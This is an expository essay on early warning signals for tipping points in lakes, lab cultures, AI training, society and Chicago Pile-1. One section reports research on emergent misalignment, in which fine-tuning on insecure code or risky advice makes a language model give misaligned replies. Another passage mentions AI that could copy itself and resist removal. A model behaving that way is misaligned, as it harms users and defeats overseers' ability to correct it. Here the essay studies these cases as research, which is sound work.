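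Factors other than nutrients also matter. *Measuring Resilience and Stability with Dissolved Oxygen and pH Data*, a 2025 conference abstract, covers whole-lake nutrient additions in five years, with results ranging from no bloom to substantial blooms. In another project, described in Midwest CASC's *A Case of the Blues*, researchers dyed Peter Lake blue to reduce the light reaching the algae and see how hard it then was to cause a bloom. If a lake does have a threshold, the nutrient level at which it occurs probably depends on the light and on what is living in the water.

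The group has repeated these experiments often enough to count false alarms as well. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) covers six whole-lake additions, five of which produced blooms. In all but one case, at least one signal appeared before the algae peaked. *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss* (Pace, 2017) reports few alarms before weak blooms and more before large ones.

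*Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* pooled data from years with and without added nutrients. Alarms based on the standard deviation were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent when a lake was heading for a bloom as when it wasn't. These figures are roughly the lake equivalent of the likelihood ratio that Rietkerk and colleagues wanted for the Atlantic but could get only from a toy model. With the same prior odds of 0.5 as in their example, one such alarm would raise the probability of a bloom from 33% to between 56% and 81%. Later alarms from the same lake would add less, because their windows share most of their data.

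Autocorrelation did much worse, and was not more likely to give a true alarm than a false one for any variable. Signals based on differences between places in the lake gave little or no warning. *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation* (Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) had reported such signals before a bloom in an earlier experiment, and none in the reference lake, so even this group could not repeat all its successes.

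### Nudge it and time the recovery

All these signals are indirect, because the researchers wait for the weather to disturb the lake and infer from the fluctuations how fast it recovers. If you can disturb a system yourself, you can time its recovery directly. If you remove a tenth of a population and half of the gap closes in two days, the return rate is $\ln 2 / 2 \approx 0.35$ per day. If half of the gap takes ten days to close after the same removal later on, the rate has dropped to about 0.07 per day. This works without a long record and without knowing how strong the natural disturbances are.

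In 2012 Annelies Veraart and colleagues deliberately pushed a laboratory culture of cyanobacteria towards a tipping point. Very bright light harms these bacteria, but a dense population shades itself. If it thins out, more light reaches the survivors and the population thins further, so above a critical light level it collapses. The researchers raised the light in steps and occasionally diluted the culture slightly to see how fast it grew back. Recovery slowed and autocorrelation rose over a wide range of light levels before the collapse, but random variation prevented them from predicting when it would come. They suggested a more modest use for recovery rates, which was to rank systems from resilient to fragile.

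Lei Dai and colleagues published a similar experiment with yeast the same year. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside the cell and share the product with their neighbours, so a dense population can live on sucrose where a sparse one starves. Each day the researchers moved a small part of each culture into fresh food, making that part smaller to bring the yeast closer to collapse. Fluctuations in the population became larger and lasted longer near the tipping point. Because the researchers had many cultures, they could also start populations at different densities, see which died out, and map the tipping point directly.

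As the yeast populations neared the tipping point, smaller disturbances could also make them collapse. The nudge used in this method might therefore cause the collapse itself, which for a flask of yeast would mean losing a day's work.

### Lakes that nobody prepared

According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review of ecosystem studies, theory gives more reason to expect critical slowing down in shallow lakes than anywhere else. Ordinary lake monitoring should therefore be a favourable test, but the results are poor.

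O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, used long plankton records from nine lakes, including Windermere in England and Lake Kinneret in Israel. To decide which lakes had tipped, they first looked for a sudden break in the amount of plankton over time, a matching break when they plotted plankton against temperature and nutrients, two separate clusters of values, and signs of hysteresis. They treated phytoplankton (drifting algae and similar organisms) and zooplankton separately, giving 18 cases. Only four qualified, and in no lake did both kinds of plankton tip. Many of the other records contained abrupt changes, but of types that needn't involve slowing down.

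O'Brien and colleagues then tested the signals on 44 time series that led up to a tipping point and 242 that didn't. Most indicators did no better than a coin toss. The classical method, which moves a window along a single record, was right about 29% of the time on yearly data. The best method combined several records and was right 71% of the time on yearly data and 59% on monthly data, but the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included 50%.

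A high detection rate can mislead when the false alarm rate is also high. One version of EWSNet, a machine learning model, detected 92% of the approaching tipping points in monthly data, but also gave false alarms in 80% of the series without one. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is therefore $0.92/0.80 = 1.15$, which would raise a probability of 33% to only about 37%. Another version, with the data scaled differently, missed 88% of the tipping points.

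These results may slightly understate how well the signals work. The records were monthly or yearly, while Peter Lake's were daily, and O'Brien and colleagues applied the methods to every group of plankton without choosing the ones most likely to respond. They call their classification of the lakes a best guess. But they selected the data cleaning that worked best on the series that did tip, which should have made the methods look better. They advise worrying less about tipping points in particular and monitoring loss of stability in general.

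This doesn't really contradict the Peter Lake result, because Carpenter and colleagues say they designed their experiment to give the signals the best possible chance. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter also concedes that such intense, continuous monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

### What an AI developer would need

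The experimenters' most obvious advantage was having Paul Lake as a reference. In one respect an AI developer is better off, since it can copy a model exactly, train one copy further and keep the other unchanged. It can also go back to the saved copy if training goes wrong, which no ecologist can do with a lake. But the unchanged copy is a reference only for the model itself. If the danger depends on what people do with the model, or on how fast they notice trouble, the developer would need a second society without the model for comparison.

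Developers can also collect data often enough, since they can test a model thousands of times a day. Knowing what to measure is much harder. Carpenter's team chose chlorophyll because it responds strongly to changes in the food web, and they had a model of Peter Lake that predicted the warning signals. They didn't know the precise mechanism of the shift, and they argue that the signals are useful without that knowledge, but they did know which fish ate what. Nobody has a comparable account of how an AI system would become impossible to correct, so nobody can say which measurement should start to fluctuate.

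A developer can stop its own training run about as easily as Pace's team stopped adding nutrients. It can't stop its competitors, though, so it is more like one of several farmers whose fields drain into the same lake. Stopping also helps only if the process depends on continued input, as the algal bloom depended on added nutrients. The bass had bred, so ending the additions would not have removed them. An AI system that people already relied on everywhere, or one that could copy itself and resist removal, would be more like the bass.

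Finally, the researchers could accept the loss of Peter Lake. They changed its food web, fertilized it until algae bloomed, and fertilized it again in later summers, which showed them how often an alarm is false. Developers can run similar tests on small models in closed environments, where failure does little harm. But they could not build up a record of false alarms this way at the unrecoverable threshold itself.

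## The search for similar warning signals in AI

Even small neural networks sometimes gain an ability abruptly during training, and several groups have looked for something measurable that changes beforehand. They have found some useful signals, but few involve critical slowing down.

### A network that learns late

In the classic example, a small network learns to add on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers train it on some of the possible sums and test it on the rest. It soon gets every training sum right but fails the new ones, because it has memorised the answers. Much later, with training continuing as before, its score on the new sums rises sharply. Alethea Power and colleagues described this in 2022 and called it *grokking*.

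Memorising the sums and learning the rule both give a perfect score on the training sums, so that score can't show which of the two the network is doing. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that clock addition does have a compact rule, based on waves. If you turn each number into an angle, adding the numbers becomes adding the angles, and

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b.$$

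In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined the inner workings of a trained network, identified the rule it used to do sums, and measured how far that rule had formed at each stage of training. These *progress measures* improved smoothly before the network's score on new sums changed, showing gradual progress that the test was too coarse to detect.

The essay *large language models and the critical brain hypothesis* speculates that the delay in grokking resembles critical slowing down. The resemblance is loose, because during the delay the network slowly approaches a solution it has never had, whereas in critical slowing down a system slowly returns to a state it was already in.

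### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Researchers use the term *emergent abilities* for skills that small language models seem to lack and larger ones seem to gain suddenly. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that some of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, its score is $p^{10}$:

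| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The model improves steadily, but the share of answers with all ten digits correct stays near zero and then surges. The surge still matters to anyone who needs all ten digits, and they could have anticipated it by scoring each digit separately.

Other jumps are real. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a network trained to copy the previous symbol in a sequence. It used *attention*, the mechanism that determines which other parts of a text a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) draws on. With standard attention, the network's error dropped abruptly at roughly 300 training examples. With a simplified, linear form of attention, the copying pattern developed gradually.

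Their theory treats the two ways of attending as two valleys, with the network most likely to be in the deeper one. At about 300 examples, the copying valley becomes the deeper one, but the old valley still exists, so the network can switch while its old state is still stable, as in noise-induced tipping, without critical slowing down beforehand. The overloaded boat also jumps, but its recovery slows first because it stays in its resting state until that state disappears. *Entropy Collapse* (2025), a theoretical paper about systems that amplify their own output, is therefore too broad in stating that discontinuous transitions show no critical slowing down.

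Whether a change is abrupt can also depend on the model's details. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked three models with about a billion active parameters each. One change in their attention was sharp in one model and gradual in another trained on the same data. A warning method tested on one design may therefore depend on an abrupt transition that another design doesn't have.

### Forecasting when an ability will appear

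Howe (2026) makes the most careful attempt to predict a jump in capability, in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. Howe objects that nobody had scored earlier indicators as forecasts, with a lead time, a false alarm rate and a test on new data.

This ability is called *induction*. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A comes up again, the model predicts B. A transformer does this with two components. The first records, for each token (a word or part of a word), which token came just before it. The second uses those records to find what followed A last time. Howe set an alarm to go off when the first component reached a certain strength.

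Thirty small transformers with identical settings but different random starting points learned induction between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came before the ability in all thirty runs, by a median of 975 steps, and it ranked the runs almost perfectly by when they would learn induction (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on the model's overall prediction error ranked them equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, when the jump was already happening.

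Howe also trained models that could not learn induction, because their artificial language had no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. But when Howe designed a language in which tracking the previous token was useful in itself, all ten models that could not learn induction set it off. Howe fixed this by requiring a second sign at the same time, a slight improvement in copying behaviour. The combined rule gave no false alarms in either kind of language.

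The timing rule also had to change. A fixed gap between the alarm and the jump worked in two blind tests, with the jump falling inside the forecast interval in 10 of 10 runs and then 9 of 10. But halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, more than doubled the gap. Howe found that a ratio worked better, with the jump coming at about 1.19 times the alarm step. An alarm at step 5,000 therefore gives a forecast of about step 5,950, with a range of 5,550 to 6,800. In a third blind test, the ratio's forecast range contained the jump in all five runs.

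Across the project, the combined rule gave no false alarms in 33 models that could not learn the ability, but its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. If the rule detects nearly every real case, its likelihood ratio is at least about 11. A ratio of 11 would raise a probability of 33% to about 85%, slightly more than the best of the lake alarms did.

This result is impressive, but it is one author's work on one ability in small models. The signal is a known part of a known mechanism, more like the salt transport that van Westen and colleagues proposed monitoring in the Atlantic than critical slowing down. Howe also tried a statistical probe that needed no labelled answers. In early tests on grokking it gave 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed a confirmation test that Howe had specified beforehand, because it was mostly detecting the experimenter's interventions. *Feature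 Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) proposes a different label-free measure, a ratio that compares a network's current state with the predicted point at which new structure forms. This measure would need to pass the same kind of prespecified confirmation test.

Howe accepts that most of the abilities people worry about have no known precursor. Finding precursors is a job for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes that field as lagging behind the growth in models' abilities.

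### Models that turn bad during fine-tuning

An abrupt change in a model's behaviour would be more worrying than one in its capabilities. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that *fine-tuning* a language model (training it further) on insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated questions. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Edward Turner and colleagues then reported a sharp transition inside a model as it became misaligned. Developers could watch for that transition if it reliably accompanied the bad behaviour.

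In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model, using 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. To test directly for hysteresis, they trained the model on risky advice, then safe, then risky again in some runs, and used the opposite order in others. At intervals they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another AI model grade the replies. A reply counted as misaligned if it made sense but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

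They also compared the direction the trained weights were moving just before and just after each step. A sudden turn would show up as a spike in this measure. A spike appeared near step 200, but it didn't match the rise in misaligned replies. In later phases, the measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was getting better or worse.

The apparent strong hysteresis in the model's behaviour depended on a difference in answer length. Training on risky advice produced a burst of misaligned replies, training on about 40 safe examples removed most of them, and the model then stayed aligned even when it was trained on risky advice again. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, risky advice misaligned the model a second time.

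The proposed signal failed in a setup close to the original, but the test covered one model and mostly one dataset, so it doesn't rule out sharp transitions. Rao and colleagues also point out that alignment has no smooth, well-calibrated measure. With a cut-off at 30, a model whose replies drift from a score of 35 to 25 would seem to turn bad all at once.

### Society as the system that tips

Society might also be the system that tips, with AI pushing it. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk hypothesis is that many smaller harms from AI could gradually weaken institutions until a shock they would once have survived brings them down. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) hypothesizes that near a critical threshold, the probability of crossing it and the probability of extreme losses become the same quantity. If so, records of large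 losses might indicate something about the distance to the threshold, but no measurements support this theory.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, put a number on the threshold. Their model has three main quantities, each between 0 and 1. $H$ is human skill, $D$ is the share of work that people delegate to AI, and $K$ is the AI's capability. For a population in which everyone behaves alike, the equations are

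$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D,$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma (K-H)D(1-D) + \delta D^2(1-D).$$

In the first equation, people gain skill by practising on the work they still do, and lose it by delegating. In the second, they delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and also when other people delegate. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ set the strength of each effect, and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ lets people relearn a skill they have lost completely.

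Park and colleagues then simulated many individuals with some random variation. Average human skill stayed above 0.80 while $K$ was below 0.80, then fell to 0.59 at $K = 0.85$ and 0.16 at $K = 0.90$. The steepest fall came at about $K = 0.85$, and changing the settings moved that point to values between 0.82 and 0.92.

These results come from a model built to contain a threshold. For any $K$ below 1, the equations have one stable state with full skill and no delegation, another with no skill and full delegation, and a tipping boundary between them. Running the simulation cannot show that real societies have the same two states. The collapsed state is stable even at $K = 0$, so people in the model keep delegating to a useless AI because everyone else does. The claim that lost skill barely comes back also depends on this continued delegation. Park and colleagues estimate the recovery time from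 zero skill as $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, or $100/\alpha$. But if everyone practises again ($D = 0$), skill returns to one half in about $4.6/\alpha$ under the first equation.

The paper fits its model to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries in the international PISA tests, with internet use standing in for delegation. The fit is good for a model with only three fitted constants. But the average score across developed countries fell by less than 6% between 2003 and 2022, so the data provide little evidence about a sudden collapse. The paper's conversion from benchmark scores gives GPT-4 a $K$ of 0.86 in March 2023, already past the threshold of 0.85. A collapse could take years to show, so this doesn't refute the model, but it makes 0.85 hard to use as a warning level.

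The extrapolation method used for the Atlantic would also overestimate the tipping point in this model. The return rate of the full-skill state is $\gamma(1-K)$, which falls linearly to zero at $K = 1$, so extrapolating from even perfect measurements would predict tipping at 1. The simulated collapse comes at about 0.85 because random variation pushes people over the boundary early.

### What is supposed to recover?

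The main objection to looking for critical slowing down in AI is that the concept describes one system fluctuating around a resting state, but a developer's successive models are separate objects. Disturbing one model does not affect the next.

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compares six models from the open Pythia family, with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. It measures the size of the gradient, which indicates how steeply a model's error changes as its weights change. At one billion parameters the gradient was 37% below the trend, and the paper interprets this dip as critical slowing down, the slower recovery from disturbances that can precede a tipping point. But the six models were trained separately, so no disturbance carries over from one to another and there is no recovery to time. The paper also attributes part of the dip to the architecture of the one-billion-parameter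 model.

You could get round this by training many copies at each size and checking whether their results spread out before a jump. But a wider spread wouldn't necessarily mean that anything had slowed down. If a fraction $p$ of the copies have an ability and the rest don't, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which rises until half of them have it.

A single training run is a better candidate, because the same network persists from one step to the next. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, treats training as a system in its own right but warns that its data and learning rate usually change along the way, so the resting state keeps moving. There is a second difficulty. Let $h$ be the curvature of the error surface around a low point and $\eta$ the learning rate. In the simplest form of training, each step multiplies a small deviation by

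$$1 - \eta h.$$

If $\eta h$ is small, the deviation fades slowly. At $\eta h = 2$ the factor is $-1$, so the deviation changes sign at every step and never fades. Farid reports that training at practical learning rates runs at about this limit. In a small transformer, several curvatures were 5% to 14% above the limit and training didn't break down. An alarm for lost stability would therefore go off throughout healthy training. The autocorrelation of such a deviation would also approach $-1$, while the classical warning signal is a rise towards $+1$.

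Critical slowing down seems to appear when a language model writes text. The control parameter is the *temperature*, a setting that makes the choice of each next token more or less random. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) tracked how often a proper noun appeared at each position in the generated text. In a partly trained model, this frequency took longer to settle at intermediate temperatures, from about training step 100 onwards. The equations used for the Atlantic fit this case fairly well, because the text has something like a resting state. But the transition is between styles of output, and there is no reason to think it is related to dangerous capabilities.

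Society may be the best candidate. It persists while one model replaces another, so the series of models can act as the control parameter, and the objection that models are separate objects no longer applies. It is much less clear whether society has a resting state.

### What a fair test would look like

A fair test could begin with small models like Howe's, because their jumps are repeatable and matching models exist that cannot learn the ability. Researchers would save copies at regular points in training, hold the data and learning rate fixed, and make a small random change to each copy's weights. They would resume training and measure how long each copy took to recover its earlier performance. If critical slowing down gives a useful warning, recovery times should lengthen before the jump and stay short in models that never jump.

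Researchers testing a warning rule would have to define a jump and set the alarm level beforehand, then try the rule on new runs with different settings. They should also compare it with the simple prediction-error rule and Howe's precursor on both lead time and false alarms. A method that gives no earlier warning than the prediction error is of little use, even if it ranks the runs well.

Howe notes that laboratories have only a single run at the scale of the largest models, with no matching model that lacks the ability. They could create such a model by leaving out the training data that the ability needs, but a full-size version would cost roughly as much as the original.

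For society, the nearest equivalent to a nudge is to switch off an organisation's AI for a day and time how long staff take to restore normal service. If recovery took longer at each drill, with comparable work, that would suggest the organisation was losing its ability to cope. However, new models arrive every few months and people can take years to build a skill, so staff may never settle before the next change. The drills might also help staff build skills. In Park and colleagues' model, periodic AI failures raise human capability 2.7-fold because people have to practise.

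## Chicago Pile-1 and a critical point that could be calculated

The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor had a number they could measure every day that showed how far they were from the threshold. Researchers looking for warning signals in AI have no such number. The physicists crossed their threshold deliberately on 2 December 1942, in a squash court under the football stands at the University of Chicago. Yudkowsky and Soares use the story to argue that people must understand a threshold before they approach it. The records of the experiment support much of that argument, but they also show that the team found its threshold in small steps, much as defenders of iterative deployment would advise.

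Chicago Pile-1 was a stack of about 45,000 graphite bricks, many of them holding lumps of uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases two or three fast neutrons. The graphite slowed these neutrons, which made them much more likely to split other uranium atoms.

### What goes into *k*

A pile can run only if its multiplication factor *k*, the new fissions per fission, reaches 1. In a pile so large that no neutrons escape, *k* is the product of four factors:

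$$k_\infty = \eta\,\varepsilon\,p\,f.$$

The first, $\eta$, is the number of new neutrons produced for each slow neutron the uranium absorbs, about 1.33 for natural uranium. Some fast neutrons split an atom before they slow down, which raises the number of neutrons by a factor $\varepsilon$ of about 1.03. The share of neutrons that slow down without uranium capturing them is $p$, perhaps 0.88. The share of slow neutrons that uranium absorbs, rather than graphite or impurities, is $f$. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), the declassified report on the experiment, gives values of about 0.87 for $f$. The product of the four factors is about 1.05.

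The margin was small. If less pure graphite had lowered $f$ to 0.82, $k_\infty$ would have been 0.99, and no pile of any size would have sustained a reaction. Two early test piles in New York had reached only 0.87 and 0.92. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), nobody knew then whether *k* could exceed 1, so physicists were unsure whether the threshold existed, let alone where it was.

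A real pile also loses neutrons through its surface, and a bigger pile loses a smaller share of them. For a sphere of radius $R$,

$$k = \frac{k_\infty}{1 + \pi^2 L^2/R^2},$$

where $L$ is a measure of how far a neutron wanders before something absorbs it, about 26 cm here. Setting $k = 1$ gives the critical radius:

$$R_c = \frac{\pi L}{\sqrt{k_\infty - 1}}.$$

According to Argonne National Laboratory, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago project, recalled watching Fermi work out the equation for the critical size on a blackboard when he visited to recruit him. The difficulty was finding $k_\infty$ accurately enough to use the equation. The critical radius is about 3.6 m if $k_\infty$ is 1.054, but 4.8 m if it is 1.03.

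### Thirty piles too small to run

The team first built thirty smaller piles, according to both the U.S. Department of Energy and Fermi, in *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1*. The piles in Fermi's report were all the same size, about 2.5 m square and 3 m high, but differed in their materials.

Each had a source of neutrons near the bottom. The physicists put indium foils at different heights, where neutrons made them radioactive, and measured how quickly the neutron intensity fell on the way up. It falls more slowly in a better mixture of uranium and graphite. If $b$ is the height over which the intensity falls to 37% and $a$ is the effective width of the pile, then

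$$k_\infty = 1 + L^2\left(\frac{2\pi^2}{a^2} - \frac{1}{b^2}\right).$$

In pile 18, $b$ was 62.7 cm, which gave a $k_\infty$ of 1.032. In pile 27, with purer graphite, $b$ was 64.5 cm and $k_\infty$ was 1.039. Neither pile could ever run, but the difference of less than 2 cm in $b$ showed that the critical radius would be about 4.7 m with the first material and 4.1 m with the second. A later pile containing some uranium metal gave a $k_\infty$ of 1.07 for the metal, so the team put the metal at the centre of the real pile.

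### Counting down to zero

The other measurements came from Chicago Pile-1 itself as it grew. Uranium emits a few neutrons without any prompting. Each one leads on average to $k$ neutrons in the next generation, $k^2$ in the one after, and so on. If $k$ is below 1, the total is finite:

$$M = 1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}.$$

Physicists call $M$ the *subcritical multiplication*.

| *k* | *M* | 1/*M* |
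|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |

$M$ rises steeply near the threshold, which makes it hard to extrapolate. But $1/M$ equals $1 - k$, which falls to zero exactly when the pile becomes critical. Suppose $M$ is 5 after 40 layers of bricks and 10 after 45. Then $1/M$ has dropped from 0.2 to 0.1, and if it keeps falling at the same rate, the pile will go critical at layer 50.

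This is close to the mathematics of critical slowing down, with $1 - k$ in place of the return rate. Fermi noted that when *k* was just below 1, the pile's neutron intensity took a long time to settle. Climate scientists would like to predict a tipping point in the Atlantic circulation the way the Chicago team predicted the pile's critical point, but the team had the advantage of knowing the equation and being able to add one layer at a time.

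Every night they left an indium foil near the centre of the pile and measured its radioactivity in the morning. A bigger pile contains more uranium, which emits more neutrons anyway, so Fermi corrected for size by dividing the square of the pile's effective radius by the foil's count. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* explains that this figure would stay constant if $k_\infty$ were exactly 1. If $k_\infty$ is higher, the figure falls to zero at the critical size. The last column below shows where a straight line through each reading and the one above it would reach zero.

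| Layers built | Foil count per minute | Radius² ÷ count | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 |
| 41 | 850 | 98 | 51 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 | 54 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 55 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

Fermi put the critical point at about layer 56. The early straight-line forecasts predicted it up to seven layers too early, erring on the safe side because this curve flattened as it fell. If the curve had steepened, every forecast would have been too late, so anyone using the method on a new system needs some idea of the curve's shape beforehand.

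The measurements also kept the team from building much too large a pile, as calculation alone would have led them to do. Smyth says the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The physicists had planned a generous sphere, about 3.9 m in radius, to be confident the pile would work, and the test piles had made $k_\infty$ look 0.003 or 0.004 lower than it was. By the formula above, the finished sphere would have had a *k* of roughly 1.008 if its materials had been equally good throughout, which is dangerously high because of the timing of neutrons. The team would probably have noticed the problem anyway while withdrawing the control rods.

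### An afternoon in the squash court

The crew finished layer 57 on 1 December. Strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept the pile below critical, and any one strip would have been enough to do this. Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson, who led the two construction crews, measured the activity and concluded that the pile would go critical if they removed the strips. They locked the strips in place and left the experiment for the next day.

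In the morning George Weil began drawing out the last control rod in steps, while Fermi watched the instruments. After each step the counters sped up and then levelled off, and Fermi predicted each level. At 11:35 an automatic safety rod went into the pile because its trip level was too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. In the afternoon he ordered the control rod out by another foot and told Compton that this time the trace would not level off, and it kept climbing. The pile ran for a reported 28 minutes and reached about half a watt.

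With all the absorbers removed, *k* was about 1.0006. Each generation of fissions was therefore 0.06% larger than the last, and the reaction took about 1,155 generations to double. If every neutron emerged at once, a generation in a graphite pile would last about a thousandth of a second. The reaction would then have doubled every 1.2 seconds, far too fast for an operator to control by moving a rod by hand.

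About 0.65% of the neutrons saved the situation. These *delayed neutrons* come from the decay of the fragments that fission leaves behind, about 13 seconds later on average. They are few, but they are so late that they dominate the average generation time:

$$0.9935 \times 0.001 + 0.0065 \times 13 \approx 0.086 \text{ seconds}.$$

By this rough calculation, the pile's intensity doubled about every 100 seconds. But Fermi found that with one of the rods a centimetre from its critical position, the intensity took about four hours to change appreciably.

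The delay helps only while the reaction depends on the late neutrons. If the immediate neutrons can sustain it alone, the pile is *prompt critical*, which happens when $0.9935k = 1$, or at a *k* of about 1.0065. At a *k* of 1.02, the intensity would double roughly every twentieth of a second.

Yudkowsky and Soares report that the pile doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000 times. The arithmetic is right ($2^{14} = 16{,}384$), but the inputs are less certain. Fermi wrote that with the cadmium fully out, the intensity doubled about every minute and the "relaxation time" was about two minutes. That term normally means the time to grow by a factor of 2.72, but Smyth used it for the doubling time, which may be where the two minutes came from. The U.S. Department of Energy notes that the accepted starting time is now 3:36 instead of 3:25. If the shutdown was still at 3:53,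 the run lasted 17 minutes, and doubling every two minutes would give a rise of about 360 times. The 16,000 is therefore a calculation and not an instrument reading, though their argument doesn't depend on it.

### Understanding against safety theatre

In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the experiment looked unsafe. High school dropouts stacked the bricks. The control rod was a wooden plank with a cadmium sheet nailed to it, and there was no containment building. General Leslie Groves, who directed the atomic bomb project, had wanted a site outside the city, but its construction was running late. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Chicago was safe because Fermi understood the pile, and that inspectors and a thick safety handbook would not have helped if nobody had.

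They also stress how narrow the working range was. Below a *k* of 1, a pile can't produce useful power, and at 0.65% above 1 it runs away. They describe this as the difference between a reactor and an explosion, though a graphite pile would have wrecked itself long before it could explode like a bomb. That would still have been dangerous in the middle of a university. Someone who had only seen smaller piles, and didn't know the theory, would have had no reason to expect the change.

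Yudkowsky made this point in 2008 in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, using the difference between a *k* of 0.9994 and one of 1.0006. If Fermi had assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56, he would have been badly wrong. Yudkowsky called the comparison with self-improving AI inexact. Neutrons repeat the same step, but an AI can't make the same improvement to itself twice, so how strongly one improvement feeds into the next (its feedback gain) would be much harder to calculate.

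Yudkowsky and Soares also do not claim that Fermi was certain to be right. Their example of a surprise is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected the lithium-6 in the bomb's fuel to react and assumed the lithium-7 would not, but the lithium-7 also reacted and produced more fuel for the explosion. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* gives the yield as three times the prediction, but the usual figures, 15 megatons against an expected 6 or so, make it two and a half times. If a similar surprise had appeared in Chicago only at high neutron intensity, it might have pushed *k* to 1.02 before anyone could insert more cadmium.

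Later reactors did have an unexpected effect that depended on power. At Hanford in 1944, the first full-scale reactor shut itself down some hours after starting because fission had produced xenon-135, a strong neutron absorber. Luckily, the xenon lowered *k*. The Chicago run was at far too low a power to reveal the effect, and it could not guarantee that a surprise at higher power would make the reactor less reactive.

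The designers of Castle Bravo couldn't start small as Fermi did, because you can't set off a hydrogen bomb at a thousandth of its yield to see how it behaves. Fermi could run his pile at half a watt, stop it, and go up to 200 watts ten days later.

### When experts disagree about the location

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine the same bricks in a world without Fermi, where two characters, Salviati and Simplicio, argue about them. Salviati warns that the bricks behave like a typical self-reinforcing process that will explode if pushed far enough. Simplicio replies that every such process must hit a limit somewhere. Salviati points out that a bullet's speed also has a limit, but the bullet still pierces skin. Simplicio says he sees no reason to worry, since scientists can't agree where the dangerous threshold is. Salviati answers that the disagreement is a reason to worry more, because it means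 nobody understands the bricks well enough to find a safe working range.

Salviati is right if the experts agree that there is a threshold. If everyone knows that a pile goes critical at layer 56, the builders can safely stop at layer 50. Now suppose the experts know only that it goes critical somewhere between layers 30 and 80, with each layer equally likely. A pile of 50 layers then has a 40% chance of being past the threshold, and the builders would have to stop at 30 to be sure they hadn't passed it.

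Disagreement about whether a threshold exists is different from disagreement about where it is. If half the experts think the bricks can never sustain a reaction, that ought to lower your estimate of the danger, if they have decent reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares partly about whether a threshold exists. Physicists had the same doubt about uranium before 1942, and they settled it by purifying the graphite and measuring *k* again. AI researchers have no comparable measurement, so Salviati's answer rebuts people who accept the danger and dispute its location, but it gives people who doubt the threshold exists little reason to change their minds.

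### What the smaller piles did show

The history also shows that smaller piles did hint at what was coming. Between layers 15 and 54, the pile's height increased less than fourfold, while the foil count rose almost 300-fold. At a *k* of 0.9994, just short of critical, $M$ is already about 1,700. For more than a week, the team could use its readings to predict the threshold with increasing accuracy. It could locate the threshold by learning step by step because one measurable number fell smoothly to zero there.

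The 0.65% range between critical and prompt critical was also wider in practice than it sounds. Near the end, each layer of bricks raised *k* by about 0.0012, so prompt criticality was about five layers past critical. The crews laid roughly four layers a day, so to reach prompt criticality they would have had to keep building for more than a day after their measurements showed they should stop, and then remove all the cadmium.

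Safety procedures mattered more at Chicago Pile-1 than the story of planks and dropouts suggests. Fermi lists three sets of control rods and a "liquid control squad" ready to flood the pile with cadmium solution, and says that everyone rehearsed the precautions. During construction, the team inserted cadmium strips well before the critical layer and removed them only once a day, to take measurements. In his technical report, Fermi writes that an automatic safety device ended the first run, although the official history says he gave the order. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the physicists still could not be sure of controlling the reaction. When asked what he would do if something went wrong, Fermi said he would walk away "leisurely".

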